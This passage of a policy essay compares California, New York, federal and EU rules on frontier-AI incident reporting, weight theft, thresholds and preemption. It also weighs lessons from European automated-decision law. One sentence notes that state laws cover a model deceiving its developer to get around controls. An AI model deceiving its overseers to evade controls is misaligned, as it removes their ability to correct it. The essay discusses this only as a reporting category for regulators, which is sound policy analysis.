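Suppose instead that hackers copy the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and that nobody has been hurt yet. Whoever has the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards, so regulators would surely want to know. But under the California and New York laws, theft of the weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the developer could lawfully leave the theft unreported in both states.

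The EU code gives developers five days to report serious security breaches, including stolen weights. A developer might still argue that it need not report such a breach, because the AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes to people, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. According to a summary from Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would cover the theft of weights without requiring an injury.

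New York's 72-hour deadline is the strictest of the three, but this theft never triggers it. Trahan's idea of floor preemption has the same problem, because somebody has to decide whether a state law is "more protective" than the federal one. If New York's rule had a shorter deadline than the federal rule but a narrower definition, a judge who compared the laws as a whole could uphold either. It would be better to compare them clause by clause, so that New York could keep its deadline while the federal definition applied.

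Both American laws require reports from every company that trains a model above the threshold, but the penalties for failing to report apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A well-funded start-up with a dangerous model and few customers would have a duty to report that nobody could enforce with a fine.

Information that reaches one regulator may also stay there, because New York's office can share reports with other government bodies but does not have to. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would give other states early warning without requiring the company to file again. But each additional reader increases the risk of a leak, which matters when a report describes a weakness that others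 could exploit.

### Where the comparison with frontier models fails

Automated decisions about loans and benefits are numerous, mostly local and usually reversible. Frontier models differ from these systems in ways that make some lessons from Europe more useful and others nearly useless.

#### Few developers

Only a few companies can train a frontier model, and they are rich. If legal advice on one state's frontier law cost $100,000, advice on 50 such laws would cost $5 million. That is 1% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and 0.05% for one with $10 billion. The argument that varied rules protect established companies from start-ups is therefore weaker for frontier developers than it was for lenders, at least while the laws exempt smaller developers from their heaviest duties.

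The small number of developers also makes a central regulator more attractive. Experts who can evaluate these models are scarce, and 27 national authorities or 50 states could not all hire enough of them.

The rarity of reportable incidents undermines the case for measuring results. California and New York will both publish yearly summaries of the incidents that developers report, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. With perhaps a dozen developers and a definition that usually requires somebody to be hurt, a summary may well contain no incidents. Readers could not tell whether the law had worked, the companies had been lucky, or a developer had failed to report an incident. If there are only one or two incidents, removing the company's name will not hide its identity. Regulators would learn more from near misses, such as a stolen copy of a model that the developer recovered or an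 attack that a monitor stopped in time. The state laws cover only one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls and thereby shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

#### Harm that crosses borders

Brandeis's case for letting states experiment depends on the effects staying local. Frontier models do not meet that condition, because a model that a lenient state fails to check could help someone attack a hospital anywhere. This is the best reason for a common minimum standard, and it makes it hard to defend leaving some states without rules as an experiment.

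More encouragingly, a developer cannot vary the safety of a model's training by state, as a lender can vary its explanations by country, because people in California and Nevada use the same model. If one large state requires tests before release, the tests protect people everywhere, as Bradford's account of the Brussels effect would predict. The effect is weaker for safeguards added after training, such as filters on a chatbot's answers, because developers can switch them on in one country and off in another, as Glovo did with its reasons for blocking couriers.

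A floor that lets states go further is therefore more valuable for training and testing than it was for loan decisions. It is also more open to the objection about the voters in Ohio, which grows stronger as one state's rule becomes more effective.

#### Faster change

The GDPR had applied for more than five years before European law established that a credit score can itself be a decision. Frontier AI developers release new models every few months, so a detailed common definition could be obsolete before a court interprets it. This is a reason to review definitions regularly rather than try to settle them once and for all.

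John Bailey draws a related conclusion in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is reasonable, but a company can publish an honest description of inadequate precautions, so someone still needs the power to demand better ones.

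Thresholds based on the number of operations used in training show why rules need review. They are much easier to apply than the GDPR's word "solely", but they measure danger only indirectly, and better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. The European Commission can amend its threshold without new legislation. The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official raise the American threshold but not lower it. The official could therefore spare harmless models as computing gets cheaper, but would have to wait for Congress to act if smaller models became dangerous.

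The AI omnibus became law about eight months after the Commission proposed it, which suggests that legislatures can move quickly when they want to. However, its most prominent result was a delay. A duty to review the law does not guarantee that the review will make anyone safer.

#### Harm that nobody can undo

Most safeguards under Article 22 correct decisions that have already been made. The woman with the outdated income figure can still receive her missing payments. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, no comparable remedy exists. Reviews, appeals and fines are much less useful against such harm, so duties that apply before a model is released, such as impact assessments and outside tests, become more important.

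Europe has little experience with those earlier duties because national safeguards mostly required notices, explanations and reviews. The main exception is Finland's rule that a named person must approve a system's documentation before an authority uses it. The idea transfers well to frontier models, but the Finnish method does not, because it depends on the software following rules that people wrote.

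When harm would be irreversible, someone should also be able to intervene within days. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The bill would make this the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on such grounds. Having a single decision-maker avoids contradictory orders, but if the Secretary hesitates, no other federal official can act.

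When a mistake could be permanent, some duplication between regulators is worth accepting, because a second regulator may notice what the first one missed. This weakens the usual argument for uniform rules, which is that they spare companies duplication. It does not justify 50 different reporting forms, but it favours common minimum duties that more than one authority can enforce. It also counts against any ceiling that would stop a state from acting on a danger the central regulator has overlooked.
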